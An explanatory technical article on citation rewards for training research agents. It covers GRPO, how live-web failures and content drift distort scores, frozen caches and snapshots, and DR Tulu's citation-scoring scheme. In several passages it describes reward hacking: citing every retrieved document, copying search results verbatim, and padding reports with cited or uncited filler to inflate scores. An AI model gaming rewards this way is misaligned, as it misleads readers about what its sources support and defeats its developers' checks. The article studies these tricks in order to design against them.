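# Frozen web snapshots, document caches and simulated search for training research agents to cite accurately

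## How a citation becomes a reward, and where the web enters the calculation

A research agent is a language model that runs searches, reads pages and writes an answer or a report, usually with citations. In *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of AI agents, Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) list literature reviews and market analyses as typical tasks for such an agent. The citations let a reader check the report, but a model can easily cite a real web page for a claim that the page does not make.

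Reinforcement learning can train against this. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rates each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the better-rated behaviour more likely. A citation reward is the part of the score that depends on whether citations exist and support their claims. Computing it on the live web, meaning current search engines and pages at the moment of use, is expensive because every search costs money, and unstable because results and pages change between the agent's search, the scoring and any later rerun. Several research groups have therefore recorded the web during training or replaced it with something that doesn't change. This makes the reward cheaper and more stable, but an agent that learned to cite in a frozen environment may or may not cite accurately on the live web.

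### One rollout

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including the searches, the returned text and the final answer. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent with eight billion parameters that can take four kinds of action. It can think (write out reasoning), call a tool (a web search, a page reader or a search of academic papers), answer, or cite (wrap a claim in a tag that points to a source). After a tool call, the software runs the request and adds the returned text to the model's input, and the model chooses its next action. This repeats until the model gives its answer.

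In an invented example, an agent is asked how many people ride a city's trams. It searches for the operator's statistics and gets a list of results, each with a short extract, or snippet. It opens the operator's page, which gives 41 million passengers for 2024. It searches again for older figures, then writes a report whose sentence about 2024 cites the operator's page.

The model being trained is called the policy, and it chooses each next action. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) contrast the policy with older retrieval systems, which typically searched once and answered from the results. A policy decides when to search, what query to enter and when it has enough information. Training can improve or worsen each of these decisions.

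### From a report to a score

A single training step for DR Tulu produces 256 reports, far too many for people to check, so a second language model, called the judge, scores them by checking whether the cited text supports each claim. In the prompts printed in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the judge receives the question, one statement from the report and the cited snippet. It marks the snippet relevant if the snippet supports some key points of the statement, and irrelevant if the two have almost nothing to do with each other. The judge uses a separate prompt to decide whether sentences without a citation needed one.

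These two checks correspond to citation precision and citation recall. Precision is the extent to which the citations given are relevant to their claims or support them. Recall is the extent to which the claims that need support have it. Formulas vary widely between studies. A snippet that backs only "some key points" of a sentence passes the precision check above, so a high score does not necessarily mean that every detail is right.

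A simpler reward would score only the final answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that this misses shortcuts and hallucinations, since an agent that relies on them can still earn the full reward if its answer is correct. An agent rewarded for citations could exploit the reward by citing every document it retrieved, so *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) scores whether the cited documents cover every step needed to derive the answer and penalizes irrelevant ones.

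### From scores to an update

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, turns these scores into changes to the model. DR Tulu's developers used a version of it. The policy makes several rollouts of the same question, and the algorithm compares each with the rest of its group. If the G rollouts in a group score r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

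A positive advantage makes the text of that rollout more probable in future, and a negative one makes it less probable. The algorithm multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the text's new probability to its old one, and limits how much that ratio can affect a single update. Because the advantage depends on the other scores in the group, a score of 0.7 can be reinforced in a weak group but penalized in a strong one.

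GRPO also gives the same advantage to every token of a rollout, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If one citation lowers the score, the update also discourages the searches that led up to it, even if they were good.

### Three points of entry

The web comes into this at three points. A search engine ranks pages in response to the policy's query. A server then delivers the text of the page that the policy opens. If the judge checks the citation at its source, a server delivers the page once more, this time for the judge. Write y for the report, L for the ranked lists, P for the page text that the policy reads and J for the page text that the judge reads. The reward is then

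r = R(y, L, P, J)

L and P already shape y, because the policy wrote the report from what it found. They can also affect the score directly. A scoring program may check that the search returned the cited source, or it may give the judge the same text the policy received, in which case J = P.

An environment is non-stationary if the same action has different consequences at different times. Formal accounts of reinforcement learning, such as Lin and colleagues', separate the rule for what the agent sees next from the rule for what reward it gets. On the live web, both rules change over time. L and P belong to the first rule, and J belongs to the second.

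The search ranking is non-stationary, meaning that the same query returns different results on different days. Search phrasing that was reinforced early in training may therefore find less later. Two rollouts of the same question can also get different results minutes apart, in which case the difference between their scores is partly due to luck.

The same address can then give the policy different text, or an error. Sang and colleagues write that, for agents that operate graphical interfaces, a new layout, a pop-up or a backend update may change a page between visits, and behaviour collected on one visit may not work on the next.

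The same report with the same citations earns a different score depending on when the judge retrieves J, the text it reads. The policy never sees J and cannot change it within the rollout.

### One timeout, four reports

Suppose four rollouts of one question produce reports that are scored only on the citation reward, and they earn 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If a page that report 1 cites for half of its supported claims times out when the judge fetches it, that report's score falls to 0.4. The mean then drops to 0.6 and the standard deviation rises to 0.14.

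| Situation | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault: scores | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| No fault: advantages | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| One page of report 1 times out: scores | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One page of report 1 times out: advantages | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| All pages of report 1 time out: scores | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All pages of report 1 time out: advantages | −1.67 | +1 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
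| Every report loses 0.2: scores | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Every report loses 0.2: advantages | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Report 1 was as good as report 2, but the update now pushes the policy away from it because of a network fault. The fault also removes the penalty that the two weaker reports should have received, and if report 1 loses all its pages, the update reinforces them.

*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version. No advantage can exceed the square root of G − 1, which is 1.73 in a group of four, however extreme one corrupted reward becomes. But the differences among the uncorrupted rollouts shrink towards zero as the corruption grows. In the example, the gap between reports 2 and 3 narrows from 2 to 1.41.

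Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes one for an agent from Alibaba. With this variant, the advantages in the first timeout case would be −0.2, +0.2, 0 and 0. Report 1 would still be penalized unfairly, but the gap between reports 2 and 3 would stay at 0.2, the same as before the fault.

The last case in the table is much less harmful. If an outage lowers every report's score by the same amount, the group mean falls by that amount too, and the advantages stay the same. If the outage reduces every score to zero, the advantages are all zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group but isn't harmed. On the web, though, a fault rarely affects every report equally. When one site goes down, only the reports that relied on it lose points, so a single outage can change the four scores by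 different amounts, as four separate faults would.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested the effect of such faults by deliberately corrupting rewards while training models to write code. In one condition they inverted all the test results of a group with a probability of 10%, and in another they did so for single rollouts. Inverting a whole group reverses its advantages, whereas a uniform loss of reward would leave them unchanged, but at that rate the average signal still points the right way, at 80% of its strength. Qwen3 8B ended at 0.884 without noise, 0.883 with group-level noise and 0.863 with single-rollout noise. GLM4 9B ended at 0.884, 0.895 and 0.835 respectively. The single-rollout figures come from only one or two training runs each, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

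Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, studied failures in the policy's own tools. They trained a model to plan trips in a local sandbox where tools randomly returned error messages, then tested it with working tools. Failure rates of up to 5% made little difference. At 10%, training became slower and more erratic, and the final success rate fell clearly. The policy in that experiment could see the error and try something else, which it cannot do when the judge's fetch fails.

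Neither experiment involved citations, but they suggest that a few random faults in a hundred are tolerable and that timeouts alone are a rather weak reason to leave the live web. Faults that repeatedly affect the same sites are more worrying. If a newspaper blocks the program that fetches pages for the judge, every report citing that newspaper loses points, and the policy has a steady incentive to cite something else, however good the newspaper is. Plesner and colleagues note that their experiments do not model such persistent blind spots.

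Engineering can catch some of this. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains browser agents on live websites, logs why each rollout ended, so that developers can tell a model failure from a blocked request or a crashed server. Tongyi DeepResearch's software retries failed calls and switches to a backup search service. According to its technical report, it is nearly impossible without such measures to tell whether a poor result comes from the policy or the environment. Retries don't help when a page loads normally but its text has changed.

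### The price of searching

The cost of search is roughly the number of rollouts times the searches per rollout times the price per search. DR Tulu's training settings were 4,000 steps, 32 questions per step, 8 rollouts per question and at most 10 tool calls per rollout. That makes about a million rollouts and at most 10.2 million tool calls. Brave's search pricing page, *Getting started*, listed $5 per 1,000 requests in late November 2026. If every call were a search at that price, the searches would cost about $51,000.

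The actual bill for such a run would be lower, because some tool calls read pages instead of searching and a policy seldom uses its full allowance. The demonstrations that Shao and colleagues used to prepare the model averaged between 3.1 and 5.4 calls on questions that needed long answers. Four searches per rollout would bring the bill to about $20,000. CostBench's *All Serper Plans & Pricing*, a third-party listing for the service through which DR Tulu searched Google, shows prices from $1.00 per 1,000 queries for small buyers down to $0.30 for the largest. One run would therefore cost roughly thousands to tens of thousands of dollars before any savings from caching, and every repeat with a changed setting would incur that cost again.

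Rate limits can constrain training more than price does. Brave's standard plan allows 50 requests a second, so the 2,560 calls in one full training step take at least 51 seconds. Shao and colleagues found that extra computing power did not make their training faster, because the rate limits of outside services determined its speed.

### Two meanings of "supported"

What a citation reward measures depends on which text the judge reads. If the judge reads the retrieved text that the agent was shown, the reward measures whether that text supports the cited claim. A judge that reads the live page instead checks whether a reader who follows the citation now would find support for the claim there.

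The tram report's claim about 41 million passengers can be supported by the retrieved text or the live page without being supported by both. If the operator replaces its 2024 figures with those for 2025, the retrieved text still supports the claim, but the live page no longer does. The agent did nothing wrong, but the reader can no longer check the number. This kind of change, where a page's content changes but its address stays the same, is called content drift. The opposite happens when the search tool returns a snippet that cuts off before the figure, and the agent supplies 41 million from memory or by guessing. The live page then supports the claim, but the retrieved text does not.

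A reward for support in the retrieved text trains the agent to report faithfully what it has read. This is the part of the job the agent controls, and the judge can score it without a network connection, so the timeout in the example could not happen. A reward for support on the live page is closer to what a reader cares about, but it brings all the instability described above. It is still an approximation, since the judge checks the page soon after the rollout and the reader may come a year later. A score in a frozen environment always measures support in the retrieved text, so an agent could score very well there and still do poorly when its citations are checked against live pages.

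### Ways of holding the web still

The replacements differ in which of L, P and J they fix.

- With stored snippets, the training system keeps the text that each search returned and gives the judge that record. This ties J to P, while L and P still come from the live web.
- A fetch cache is a store of earlier search results and page texts, which the system returns when the same request comes again. It fixes all three inputs for repeated requests, and a new query still goes out to the web unless the developers forbid it.
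- A fixed corpus is a set of documents that does not change during training, searched with a local search engine. All three inputs stay the same as long as the engine does too. The Tongyi team built one from a 2024 copy of Wikipedia for quick experiments.
- A crawl snapshot is a fixed corpus made of web pages as a crawler captured them in a given period. It fixes the same three inputs but keeps real addresses and much of the web's untidiness, so researchers can later compare the captured page with the live one.
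- In simulated search, a language model writes the search results, or the results come from an artificial document collection. An artificial collection fixes everything, whereas a model that writes results may answer the same query differently each time. Invented documents have no live page behind them, so the second meaning of support does not apply.

All of these give up something for stability. *Weblica* (2026) records the traffic of real websites and replays it to train browser agents, but acknowledges that its recordings are static and miss later updates. The Tongyi report describes a notable gap between its simulated environment and the real one. The team used the simulation to try out methods before the final training on live tools.

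Freezing the web does not make training deterministic. The policy picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so two rollouts differ even if every search returns the same list. That randomness is useful because GRPO needs differences between rollouts to compare, but variation in the judge's verdicts only adds noise. Setting the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero reduces this noise but does not remove it, although developers often treat the resulting verdicts as fixed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found in repeated trials that GPT-4.1-mini, the model that judged DR Tulu's reports during training, changed its verdict 7.9% of the time at temperature zero, compared with 13.9% at the normal setting. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that noise remains at temperature zero even when the judge's version is also fixed.

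How consistently a model marks seems to depend on the kind of task. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked physics essays repeatedly at temperature zero, and only about 10% of the marks were identical across runs. Its marks for structured questions hardly changed. Checking one sentence against one snippet looks more like marking a structured question than an essay, so citation rewards may be more consistent than essay marks.

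GRPO can nevertheless turn a small scoring error into a large update. Suppose four reports of twenty claims each deserve 0.8, and the judge wrongly rejects one supported claim in one of them. That report scores 0.75 and gets an advantage of −1.73, the worst possible in a group of four and worse than the −1.67 for losing every page to a timeout. This happens because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also tiny here. If it only subtracted the mean, the report's advantage would be −0.04. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which groups with little variation contribute larger advantages.

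## What happens to cited pages on the live web

Most of the links that current models put into research reports open if a program tries them soon afterwards. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models web search and a pool of 130 research questions. Software then paired each sentence of the resulting reports with the addresses it cited, fetched every address and ran three checks, each scored 0 or 1:

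- Link Works tests whether the address returns readable content.
- Relevant Content uses a judge, which reads up to 5,000 characters of the page, to decide whether the page deals with the topic of the claim.
- Fact Check uses a judge to decide whether the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the claim. A fact that is missing from the page scores 0.

Twelve of the 14 models scored above 94% on Link Works. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159, while 19.2% of Llama 4 Maverick's links and 16.1% of OSS-120B's failed. Fact Check scores were much lower, between 24% and 77%, so broken links are not the main problem for most models. When GPT-5.4 made up to 150 tool calls instead of 2, its links kept working but its Fact Check score fell from 79% to 17%.

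Onweller and colleagues trace the failed links to three causes. Some addresses returned a 404 error, meaning the server has no page there. Some sites blocked the program with a paywall or bot detection, often with a 403 error, and some connections timed out. Link Works scores all of these as 0, although a page that is blocked or times out may still exist. Even a 404 is ambiguous, because the page may have been removed or the model may have made up the address.

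### Telling a dead page from one that never existed

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages, to distinguish stale links from invented ones. If an address fails, the program looks for a saved copy from any date. A copy shows that the page once existed, so the program labels the link stale. Otherwise, it treats the address as invented.

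Across ten models, stale links made up 0 to 6.6% of cited addresses. OpenAI's deep research agent had the highest share, and about two thirds of its failed links were stale. Rao and colleagues think such agents search a partly outdated index. An experiment in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) fits this explanation. The researchers published pages about made-up concepts and deleted them after eleven days. The assistant Doubao kept citing the deleted pages for the remaining four days of the test, and several other services did so at a lower level.

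The Wayback Machine doesn't hold every page, so the method probably undercounts stale links. Sawood Alam looked up 5.4 million addresses for the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026). Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues had collected them for the Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024). About 26% of the addresses were dead, including 16% that the archive had copies of. The method would label the rest, nearly four in ten dead pages, as invented. The error is smaller if the pages that AI systems cite are better archived than this sample, which they may be.

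Rao and colleagues also leave 403 errors out of their count of failed links, whereas Onweller and colleagues include them. In a second experiment, on questions from experts, 6.6% to 17.0% of the addresses returned a 403, depending on the model, and most of these belonged to academic publishers. Rao and colleagues reopened 383 of them with an automated browser. About 84% showed a paywall or a bot check, 16% showed the real page, and only one was dead. A 403 therefore almost never means link rot, but a judge that receives one still can't read the page.

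### How fast pages disappear

Chapekis and colleagues measured link rot over longer periods. For each year from 2013 to 2023, they sampled about 90,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and tried to open them in October 2023. A quarter were gone, including 38% of those from 2013. The count is conservative because it leaves out pages that blocked the automated check or whose content had changed.

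These figures give a rough decay rate for a crawl snapshot. Suppose that an agent trains on a snapshot from spring 2022, and that a reader follows its citations in October 2026, four and a half years later. In the Pew sample, 15% of the pages from spring 2022 had gone after about a year and a half. If pages disappear at a constant rate, meaning that the same fraction of the survivors goes in every equal period, the share left after t years is

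S(t) = 0.85^(t / 1.5)

If 15% of the pages in a snapshot disappear from the live web every 18 months, the share remaining after four and a half years is S(4.5) = 0.85³ = 0.61. About 39% would be gone, a loss of roughly 10% a year.

The other years in the Pew sample provide a check on the constant rate:

| Year of crawl | Approximate age in October 2023 | Gone in the Pew sample | Gone at the constant rate |
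|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 years | 8% | 5% |
| 2022 | 1.5 years | 15% | 15% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 22% | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.5 years | 27% | 32% |
| 2019 | 4.5 years | 32% | 39% |

The constant rate of loss is too low at first and too high later, probably because many pages are short-lived and those that survive the first months tend to last. Each row describes different pages, so the rows do not form a true survival curve. Still, 32% of the 2019 pages were gone at the age the 2022 snapshot reaches in October 2026, so a third is a better estimate than 39% of the share of the snapshot's pages that will be gone by then.

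Other published rates would give very different answers. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) puts the yearly turnover of addresses on German university sites at about 27%, which would leave only 24% of a snapshot after four and a half years. That rate comes from comparing successive crawls, so a page that still exists but is no longer linked could count as gone. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) reports a median lifespan of 2.3 years, but this can't serve as a half-life for all pages because it was calculated only from pages that had already died.

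Pages that AI systems cite seem to last longer than random ones. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) revisited the sources in ExpertQA, a dataset of AI-written answers from 2023 whose claims experts had checked. In October 2026, 11.0% of 6,156 claim-source pairs pointed to a dead page, well below the 27% in the Pew sample for pages of a similar age. Part of the gap comes from Zhang's narrower definition of a dead page, and some of the pages that blocked the program that checked them may also be dead. But search engines tend to favour established pages, so a real difference is plausible.

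### Pages that exist but do not arrive

Dead pages caused a minority of Zhang's losses. Another 36.4% of the pairs failed openly because the site blocked the program, its rules for crawlers forbade the visit, or the connection or server failed. A further 12.2% returned status code 200, which normally means success, but had no usable content. For the remaining 40.5%, a judge could read the page and check the claim.

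The unusable responses included bot checks, refusal notices, error messages, home pages in place of the requested article, and page frames whose text loads only after a script runs. A judge that received one of these would find no support for the claim and mark the citation as bad. Four sites, Scribd, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer, accounted for 67% of the bot checks and refusal notices that arrived with an HTTP 200 status. Repeated failures on the same sites can train a policy to avoid good sources, in this case including three publishers of scientific papers.

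In a separate study, *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) tested 10,000 websites and found that 7% to 15% refused an automated browser, depending on the browser's configuration. They attribute 82% of the refusals to bot detection. Refusals depended on which company delivered a site's pages, not on the site's popularity, so choosing only well-known sites would not prevent them.

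Better fetching recovers some of these pages. Zhang's full browser, which runs a page's scripts, got a 200 from 43.5% of the pages that had blocked the simple program, though a 200 did not guarantee usable content. It also took a median of 19.7 seconds a page, against 1.6 for the simple program. Using the full browser only for suspicious responses saves time. Zhang's best simple rule flags a response if it has fewer than 930 characters of text, if the server redirected the request to the home page, or if the text resembles what the site returns for a random, non-existent address. The rule caught 86% of the unusable responses and wrongly flagged about 6% of the good ones. With it, the average fetch took 5.8 seconds, compared with 20.6 when the browser opened everything.

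Zhang's data also contain an early comparison between live search and a frozen collection. Some of the systems behind ExpertQA took their sources from Google, and others from Sphere, a static web corpus. By October 2026, a judge could read the cited page for 45% to 47% of the Google pairs but only 33% of the Sphere pairs. An agent that searches a frozen corpus can cite a page that was already old or gone when the agent wrote the answer.

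### When the page opens but the text has changed

Estimates of content drift range from about 6% to 76%, mainly because researchers define it differently. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) compared archived copies of web pages cited in scientific articles with the live pages in August 2015. The text had changed on 76% of the pages, counting almost any measurable difference as a change. About 60% to 70% of the pages cited in 2012 were still online and largely similar to their archived copies.

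*What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks*, by Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, used a definition closer to what a citation reward needs. Reviewers opened 4,500 working links from *New York Times* articles and judged whether each page still held the information the article had referred to. Thirteen percent no longer did, including 4% of links published in 2019 and 25% of those from 2009. One link, in a 2008 article about a congressional race, originally led to a New York City Council member's page on the council's site but now leads to the website of the district's current member.

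Zhang tested directly whether live pages still backed the claims they were cited for. Among readable pages where the 2023 passage had backed the claim, 5.8% no longer did. If every response with a 200 status counted as the real page, this figure rose to 21.9%, and 79% of the apparent drift came from bot checks, error pages and other unusable responses. Zittrain, Albert and Lessig had found something similar by hand in *Perma* (2014), which introduced Perma.cc, a service that saves copies of cited pages. About half of the 555 links in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the cited material. Of the 353 that returned a 200, 32 redirected elsewhere and 29 showed an error message, but only 5 led to an updated page. Much of what an automated check would record as drift is therefore link rot or blocking.

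True drift is harder for a citation reward to handle than a dead link. Jones and colleagues point out that an error message is unambiguous to a reader, while a changed page gives no sign that anything is wrong. The same is true for a scoring program. Suppose a report has 20 cited claims, and 16 had support when the agent read the pages, for a score of 0.80. If two of the supporting pages die, the program gets two errors and can exclude those claims, so the score is 14 out of 18, or 0.78. If the two pages change instead, both open normally, the judge finds no support, and the score falls to 14 out of 20, or 0.70. The log looks the same as if the agent had misreported its sources. A rule that flags short or broken pages would not catch the change. Drift can also raise a score if a page later adds a figure that the agent had guessed.

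Drift matters more the longer the gap between reading and scoring. Drift of 5.8% over three years is about 2% a year, or less than 0.1% over a two-week training run. Within a single run, blocked and unusable pages probably distort the average reward far more than drift does. Drift becomes a problem when a team rescores old reports a year later, or compares a new model with one trained on an earlier state of the web. It also affects some claims much more than others, because pages with current statistics or the names of office-holders are meant to be updated.

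### Changes in access since 2025

Blocking has become more common as AI companies collect more pages. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of global internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Over the following six months, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers such as Google's. The motive is largely economic. In mid-2025 Google's crawler read about 14 pages for every visitor that Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's read 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Cloudflare has also introduced "pay per crawl", a scheme listed in *terms.txt* (2026) that lets site owners charge AI crawlers for access.

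A rule against crawlers that collect training data does not necessarily stop a research agent that opens one page to answer a question, but some restrictions now cover agents too. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), one large network by default blocks bots it classifies as agents from pages with advertisements on newly registered domains. The law is also unsettled. In August 2026 a US federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent, in a dispute about whether the agent should have identified itself as an agent. Zhang's two programs identified themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, and a quarter of the cited addresses still refused the simpler one. An agent that identified itself as an agent would probably be refused more often.

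Web archives face some of the same barriers. The Internet Archive says it can't save everything, partly because of bot blocking, paywalls and login pages, and 18% of the addresses in the Pew sample were live but had no copy in the Wayback Machine. If such a page changes or disappears after training, its earlier text may survive only if the developers saved a copy.

Live search has also become less predictable for reasons unrelated to blocking. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) measured how consistently answer engines favoured the same pages within a website. After two weeks, 47% of the pattern remained for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, the figures were 29%, 14% and 0%. The engines write new searches for every answer, and the results of those searches also change.

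Even a fetch from the live web may return an old page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) asked AI services about 90 homepages that change often. With Anthropic's fetch tool, which reports when it retrieved each page, 65% of the answers relied on a stored copy over an hour old, and 7% on one over a week old. In tests on the researchers' own pages, OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. A judge that fetches pages through such a service may therefore check a citation against a stored copy, even though its developers believe they are scoring on the live web.

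## DR Tulu: live search in training, citations judged against stored snippets

In DR Tulu, the policy searches and reads the live web, and the citation reward comes from a judge that checks each citation against the text the policy's tools returned. The judge never fetches pages itself, so that a blocked site or an outdated copy can't mislead it.

### Training on live tools

Shao and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 16,000 demonstrations from stronger models, so the policy could already plan searches and attach citations when reinforcement learning began. It then trained for 70 days with live tools. Serper supplied Google results, Semantic Scholar supplied paragraphs from academic papers, and the free program Crawl4AI opened web pages and cut off long ones. The policy made three or four tool calls per rollout on average. The limit was 10, although one passage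 of the appendix gives it as 5.

These calls pass through *dr-agent-lib*, the project's open-source tool library, which keeps a shared fetch cache for repeated queries. Two rollouts that send the same query can therefore be compared without chance differences in the results returned for it. The example command in the library's documentation names the cache folder after the host machine, so a team running the tool server this way on several machines would build a separate cache for each.

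Most of the reward came from rubrics, each a single criterion for one question, such as that the answer should mention two particular benchmarks. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the report on each criterion at 0, 0.5 or 1, and the program combined the scores using weights. Before training, a language model used search results to write an initial set of rubrics for each question, and this set stayed in use throughout. At every step, GPT-4.1 compared each question's eight rollouts and wrote new criteria to separate the better reports from the worse ones. The program discarded any new criterion on which all eight reports scored the same, since it could not affect their advantages, and kept at most five of the rest.

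Some of the new rubrics have negative weights to penalize tricks. The tricks that Shao and colleagues describe include copying search results word for word to raise citation precision and adding irrelevant statements with citations to collect more citation reward.

Because DR Tulu's rubrics change during training, a frozen web snapshot would not have kept its reward fixed. The same report can still earn one score at step 200 and another at step 2,000.

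Three auxiliary rewards with small weights, for format, search and citations, supplement the rubrics. The format reward gives 0.5 for a properly marked answer, 0.3 for at least one citation and 0.2 for at least one search query. The search reward is the number of queries divided by three, capped at 1.

### The citation reward, step by step

Every piece of text that a tool returns carries an ID, and the policy cites a source by wrapping a claim in a tag with that ID. A citation store maps each ID to its text. The scoring then works as follows:

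1. A program extracts the claims from the report and lists the IDs that each one cites. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, which adapts this reward, each tagged passage is one cited claim and the text outside the tags counts as uncited claims.
2. For a cited claim, the program looks up the texts in the store and joins them together. The judge rates how well they support the claim: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. This is the claim's recall, r.
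3. The judge also decides whether the joined text is relevant to the claim, for a precision p of 1 or 0.
4. For an uncited claim, the judge decides whether it needs a citation. If it does, r is 0, and otherwise r is 1. Precision is 1 in both cases.
5. The program combines the two values into an F1 score, F1 = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if both are 0.

The total for the report is

citation reward = 0.6 × (mean F1 of all claims) + 0.4 × (share of cited IDs that exist in the store)

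Suppose the tram report from the earlier example makes three claims. The first two cite one snippet each.

| Claim | Judge's finding | r | p | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trams carried 41 million passengers in 2024 | The snippet gives this figure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passenger numbers have risen every year since 2020 | The snippet covers only the last two years | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 |
| The network is the busiest in the country | No citation, but the claim needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

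The mean F1 is 0.556. If both IDs exist in the store, the reward is 0.6 × 0.556 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.73.

If the policy invents the ID on the second claim, only half the cited IDs exist, which alone lowers the reward by 0.2, to 0.53. The store also has no text to show the judge for that claim, so its F1 should fall to 0 and the mean to 0.333, making the reward 0.6 × 0.333 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40. An invented ID lowers the reward less when the claim also cites a real one. If the second claim cites both its original snippet and an invented one, its F1 stays at 0.667, two of the three IDs exist, and the reward is 0.60.

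The relevance check rarely changes the score, because a text that supports a claim is nearly always relevant to it. In practice, a cited claim scores 1 for full support, 0.667 instead of 0.5 for partial support, and 0 for no support. The judge also reads all the snippets for a claim together, so an irrelevant snippet can accompany a good one without lowering the score.

A report can earn 0.4 by using real IDs, even if none of the snippets supports the claim it is cited for. This matters less once every rollout in a group uses only real IDs, because each one gets the same 0.4 and the advantages depend on whether the snippets support the claims.

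Padding is harder to rule out, because a sentence that needs no citation has an F1 of 1. Adding three such sentences to the tram report would raise its citation reward from 0.73 to 0.87 without improving any citation, so the rubrics have to discourage padding.

### What the store fixes and what keeps moving

The store fixes what the judge reads, but the searches themselves keep changing. Shao and colleagues sent 100 queries to Google twice, either in quick succession or about a week apart, and compared the top ten results:

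| Time between searches | Same first result | Results in both top tens | Results at the same rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short interval | 88% | 7.67 of 10 | 5.64 of 10 |
| About one week | 77% | 6.01 of 10 | 2.93 of 10 |

Training went through its questions about 14.5 times in 70 days, so each question came up roughly every five days. Except for cached queries, the search results would have been noticeably different each time. They would differ even more in a second training run, since the web would have changed before it started. The project has released its code, data and models, but anyone who repeats the training now will search today's web.

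The reward measures only whether the retrieved text supports a claim, so it does not encourage the policy to choose pages that are likely to stay online, or to open a page and confirm what a snippet says.

### How accurate the citations became

During reinforcement learning, citation precision on ScholarQA-CS2, a set of 100 scientific questions, rose from 65.3 to 90.5, and citation recall rose from 51.6 to 71.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not the training judge, scored the answers with the benchmark's own method, so the improvement is not limited to the training judge's scoring. But DR Tulu answers such questions mainly by searching academic papers, whose text rarely changes, so the figures are weaker evidence about citations to ordinary web pages.

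The comparison with commercial systems uses both meanings of support. Shao and colleagues checked DR Tulu's citations against the text its tools had returned. OpenAI's deep research agent gives only URLs, so they fetched those pages afterwards with Jina, a page-reading service. OpenAI's agent scored 77.4 for precision and 43.1 for recall, but it may have lost some points because pages blocked Jina or had changed. Neither problem could affect DR Tulu's stored text, so part of its lead could come from the method of checking.

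### How much the citation reward adds

The improvement may not come from the citation reward, which showed no benefit in the main experiment on it. Shao and colleagues took the model at step 650 and continued training it in two versions, one with the reward and one without. At step 1,300, the version with the reward averaged 60.6 over four benchmarks, and the version without it averaged 61.2. They conclude that the rubrics produce most of DR Tulu's gains.

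That conclusion holds for the overall quality of the reports, but the experiment is a weak test of citation accuracy. Both versions had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, so neither shows how a policy trained without it would cite. Citations also make up only about an eighth of the average, because they account for two of the four measures averaged in the ScholarQA-CS2 score, and the other three benchmarks mainly grade content and presentation. If citation precision and recall had both fallen by 8 points, the average would have dropped by only 1.

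The ScholarQA-CS2 scores alone are more informative. They were 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it, so citation accuracy probably held up over those 650 steps, although better content could have hidden a small decline.

In the longer main run, however, citation performance dropped while the citation reward was off. The developers had switched the reward off after step 650 because it had stopped improving the results and its many calls to the judge slowed training dramatically. Because of the drop, they switched it on again from step 3,350 to the end at step 4,000. Shao and colleagues don't give the size of the drop, and other changes during the run could have contributed to it. Still, the policy seems to have needed the reward again after 2,700 steps without it, about four times as long as the controlled experiment covered.

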